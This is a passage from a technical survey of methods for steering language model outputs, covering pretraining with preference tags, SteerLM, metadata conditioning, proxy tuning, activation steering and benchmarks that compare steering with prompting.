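Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. To generate text, they started from the "good" tag. The model still learns from toxic sentences, but it learns to write them after the "bad" tag. Removing the worst documents also lowered toxicity, but unlike tagging, it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

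Tagging lowered the average toxicity score of generated texts from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The classifier that supplied the tags also scored the results, so some of this gain may come from its errors. Tags on single sentences worked much better than one label for a whole document. Starting early also helped. When the aim was to avoid personal details such as email addresses, tagging throughout training gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the best model that received such feedback only in the second half.

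Models trained with the tags were still vulnerable to deliberate attack. Another language model wrote prompts meant to provoke toxic text, and these kept getting more effective over ten rounds. Korbak and colleagues report that Google's PaLM 2 used such tags on only a fraction of its pretraining data, with good results in controlling toxicity.

### Attribute values for chat replies

SteerLM, a 2023 method, applied attribute labels to chat training. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes its use on Llama 2. People rate a set of replies from 0 to 4 for attributes such as helpfulness, and a 13-billion-parameter model learns to predict these ratings. This model then rates more replies, and the developers train a 70-billion-parameter model to write each reply given the request and the reply's ratings. The trained model approximates p(y | x, a), where x is the request, y the reply and a the ratings. SteerLM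 adds the ratings to a prompt that contains the user's request, whereas CTRL received only a control code and an opening to continue.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original method doesn't enforce the requested values, and the same was true of CTRL. The revised version, SteerLM 2.0, starts from the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

p(y | x, a) ∝ p(y | x) · p(a | x, y)

The last factor comes from a model that predicts a reply's ratings. The developers sample several replies from the original SteerLM model and train the new model to match this distribution more closely.

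*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports very high perplexity for SteerLM's dialogue replies. But it tested a reimplementation with different training data and a different procedure, so the result is weak evidence against the original SteerLM.

Trained labels can also do better than a request when the attribute is a number. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *LingGen*, trained a 350-million-parameter model to hit targets for up to 40 numeric properties of a text, such as how many sophisticated words it contains. They standardised every property and measured the average squared error:

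| Method | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| LingGen | 1.08 |
| Unsteered model | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, request only | 3.11 |
| Decoding adapted from *FUDGE* | 3.74 |
| PPLM | 5.99 |

Both the older methods and the request did worse than no control. LingGen's score is less impressive than it looks because, with standardised properties, two unrelated texts differ by about 2 on this measure, and a text average in every respect would score about 1. The raw counts are better evidence of control. LingGen missed the target number of sophisticated words by 1.28 on average, compared with 3.56 for the unsteered model and 4.30 for Llama.

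### Labels that the text cannot override

CTRL's web addresses also returned. In metadata conditioning, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers put information such as a page's address in front of each pretraining document. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, credit the method with more efficient pretraining and fewer harmful outputs, and use a simple model to explain why a label helps. Without one, a language model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

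p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁, f) · p(f | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 10 percent in Reddit posts and 0.1 percent in Wikipedia articles. If the text so far fits both sources equally well, the model gives the word a probability of about 5 percent. A few more Reddit-style sentences would raise it. With a Wikipedia label, the model doesn't have to guess the source, and the probability is 0.1 percent.

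Castillo and colleagues extended this idea in Mancelle-3B, a model that reads its labels through a separate network. The part that writes the text can use this network's output but cannot change it. The labels are 844 units, each standing for a group of related features that the coming passage may have. Each unit can be marked present, marked absent or left open. The units come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. Castillo and colleagues also spliced the training documents so that the preceding text became a less reliable guide to the coming passage than the labels.

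Mancelle-3B steered more strongly than an instruction-tuned Pythia model of similar size, but its steering was only "competitive" with that of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which says that Mancelle-3B steers more strongly than prompting does on comparable open models. Mancelle-3B had a clearer advantage in robustness, since it kept to the chosen attribute under adversarial prompts on which the other models failed.

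Choosing among 844 units by hand would be tedious, so users can describe an attribute in one sentence, which a program converts into a setting of the units. The conversion is still rough. For new concepts, the similarity between these settings and ones fitted to labelled examples was 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### A small chat model as the expert

The DExperts formula found a new use in 2024, when Alisa Liu and other researchers proposed proxy tuning. The expert is now a small chat model, and the anti-expert is the base model it was made from. If z are the logits of a large base model, the new probabilities are

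p′ = softmax( z + z_chat − z_base )

The attribute is now the whole difference that chat training makes, rather than positive sentiment. Suppose a user has typed a request and only two next tokens are possible, one that begins another request and one that begins an answer. The large base model gives the answer token a probability of 40 percent, the small base model 30 percent and the small chat model 95 percent. The formula multiplies the large model's odds of an answer by the same factor by which chat training multiplied the small model's odds, which raises the large model's probability to 97 percent. Where the two small models give the same probabilities, the formula leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, so in principle it preserves the large model's greater knowledge. The method still needs the large model's logits and a shared vocabulary.

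In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues proposed decoding guided by a reward model, a method closer to FUDGE. A scorer predicts the finished reply's reward from the unfinished reply, and the program favours tokens that raise this prediction. The reward can reflect human preferences, so the same scorer can serve many kinds of request. Such scorers can have the speed and ranking problems that Rashid and colleagues found.

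### From classifier gradients to steering vectors

PPLM's line of descent is activation steering. Activations are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token at each layer. PPLM worked out a new change for every token, whereas most newer methods compute one direction in advance and reuse it. The simplest takes the average activations of texts with the attribute and subtracts the average of texts without it. The difference is the steering vector v, and at one layer the program replaces the activations h with

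h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. This costs one addition per token and no backward pass.

K-Steering is the closest modern relative of PPLM because it still follows the gradient of a classifier. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trained a small network to recognise several attributes at once from the activations at one layer. To steer, they compute a loss

L = − (average logit of the wanted attributes) + (average logit of the unwanted ones)

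and move the activations a short way in the direction that lowers it:

h′ = h − α ∇L

The gradient passes only through the small classifier, whereas PPLM had to backpropagate through the language model. The steering direction also depends on the current activations, which helps when a user wants several attributes at once. Averaging two fixed vectors halves the steering towards each attribute, and the average may not work well for the combination.

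PPLM protected fluency by staying close to GPT-2's own probabilities. Oozeer and colleagues instead searched for the largest α at which a judge model still rated the text as coherent. They tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles on three chat models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. K-Steering beat two fixed-vector methods in every comparison except one, which was a tie.

These scores came from another classifier of the same design, trained on separate examples, whose input was the last layer's activations rather than the text. To check the scores, Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the replies in the cases where K-Steering and one competing method differed most. Its judgments matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. Chance alone would produce at least that much agreement about 15 percent of the time, so the advantage in the text itself is less certain than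 the classifier scores suggest.

### Replies that have to answer the request

The older tests had no request to answer. A chat user who asks for a pancake recipe still wants a recipe when the developer steers the model towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built this requirement into the score. A judge model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

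score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent essay about the bridge would get 2, 0 and 2, and so 0 overall, though by the older measures of attribute accuracy and perplexity it would be a success. A good recipe that mentions the bridge awkwardly might get 1, 2 and 2, which gives 1.5.

The test covers the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of two layers per model. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and the other half to measure the score. For prompting, another language model wrote the steering instruction.

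Prompting averaged 0.894. Wu and colleagues' own steering method, which trains a vector on labelled replies, averaged 0.543. Plain difference vectors averaged 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Prompting led the best steering method by more on the large model (1.07 against 0.52) than on the small one (about 0.71 against 0.57).

Part of the autoencoders' poor result came from bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) relabelled the features with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The relabelled features scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only features that seemed likely to steer well, whereas AxBench gives every method a fixed list of concepts. They object that prompting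 has an unfair advantage because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This is a fair objection when judging which method is more ingenious, but someone choosing a method to use still benefits from that training.

In AxBench, every increase in steering strength made the replies follow the instruction less well. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces such damage to attention, the step in which each token draws information from earlier ones. It studies methods that steer the query, the list of numbers a token uses to find relevant keys. Adding a steering vector r with strength λ to the query adds λ(r · kⱼ)/√d to the score of each earlier token j, where kⱼ is the token's key and d is the key's length. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, but if an unimportant token's score rises by 2 more than an important one's,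 its relative weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80 percent of the attention, and ordinary steering often moved attention away from those tokens. Luo and colleagues removed the parts of the steering vector that caused this shift. This made the loss on other tasks, such as reasoning, five to seven times smaller and kept over 95 percent of the steering effect.

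### Broad attributes and exact wording

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how specific a steering target can be. Their benchmark, which the paper calls both SteerEval and SteerBench, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For sentiment, a broad target is to sound enthusiastic, a narrower one is to use celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is to include the word "hooray". The score is again a harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency, here from 0 to 4. These are the averages over the three domains for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

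| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Request with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Trained steering vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that prompting is better overall, but on this model the two approaches are about equal for broad attributes. The trained vector scored slightly higher than a plain request on all three models they tested, though prompting with three examples did clearly better on the other two. The difference vector had almost no effect on exact wording. A direction for enthusiasm in general is a poor way to produce one particular word. The old method of weighting keywords would have easily produced "hooray", though it might have repeated the word.

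A much larger test with smaller models found the same weakness. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies for 150 concepts and counted a reply as a success only if it coherently answered the prompt and contained the concept. Success rates ranged from 11 to 23 percent, depending on the model and method, and from 7 to 15 percent for surface features such as emojis or capital letters. These rates average over every steering strength tested, including many that were far too weak or too strong, so a well-chosen strength would do better.

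The right steering strength differed widely between concepts, and for some the range between no effect and broken text was narrow. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from the first few tokens of a reply whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. It scored about 0.7 out of 1 on concepts it had not seen. A program can use the classifier to reject a bad strength setting before generating the full reply.

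### Steering that matches or beats a request

By 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, got there by copying what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the steering instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each token:

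h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The program learns w, b and v for each attribute. The version that did best on AxBench learns them at every layer by making the steered activations as similar as possible to the prompted ones.

On the same concepts, this version scored 0.871 on the small Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.731, and 1.120 on the large one, where prompting scored 1.075. It scored higher because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, but on the small model they also became less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte also list scores for HyperSteer, a 2025 method in which a network turns a written instruction into a steering change. It scored 0.742 and 1.091, slightly above prompting on both models. HyperSteer needs no new training for each attribute, so the objection that steering requires a data set for every attribute no longer holds for all methods.

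Heyman and Vandeputte also tested a request and steering together, the combination missing from the earlier comparisons of prompting with FUDGE and DExperts. The task was to follow formatting instructions from IFEval. The figures are for a version that steers a single layer:

| Model | Request only | Steering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% |
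| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% |

Combining steering with the request beat the request alone on every model, by 7 to 24 points. Coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100 on Mistral but hardly changed on the larger Gemma. Steering alone was at a disadvantage because some instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that the steering vector does not encode.

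Steering also seems to help when a request goes against a model's usual behavior. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared prompting and steering on four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over safety and over writing the final answer as plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, and that a request for plain text has to overcome this tendency.

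Their steering changed only one to five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. This often kept most of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to the models' general abilities. In one example, the change led the model to begin its reply to a request for drug synthesis instructions with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without further steering. On the mathematics problems, the brief change at the start still influenced the format of the final answer, even though the models wrote out their reasoning first.
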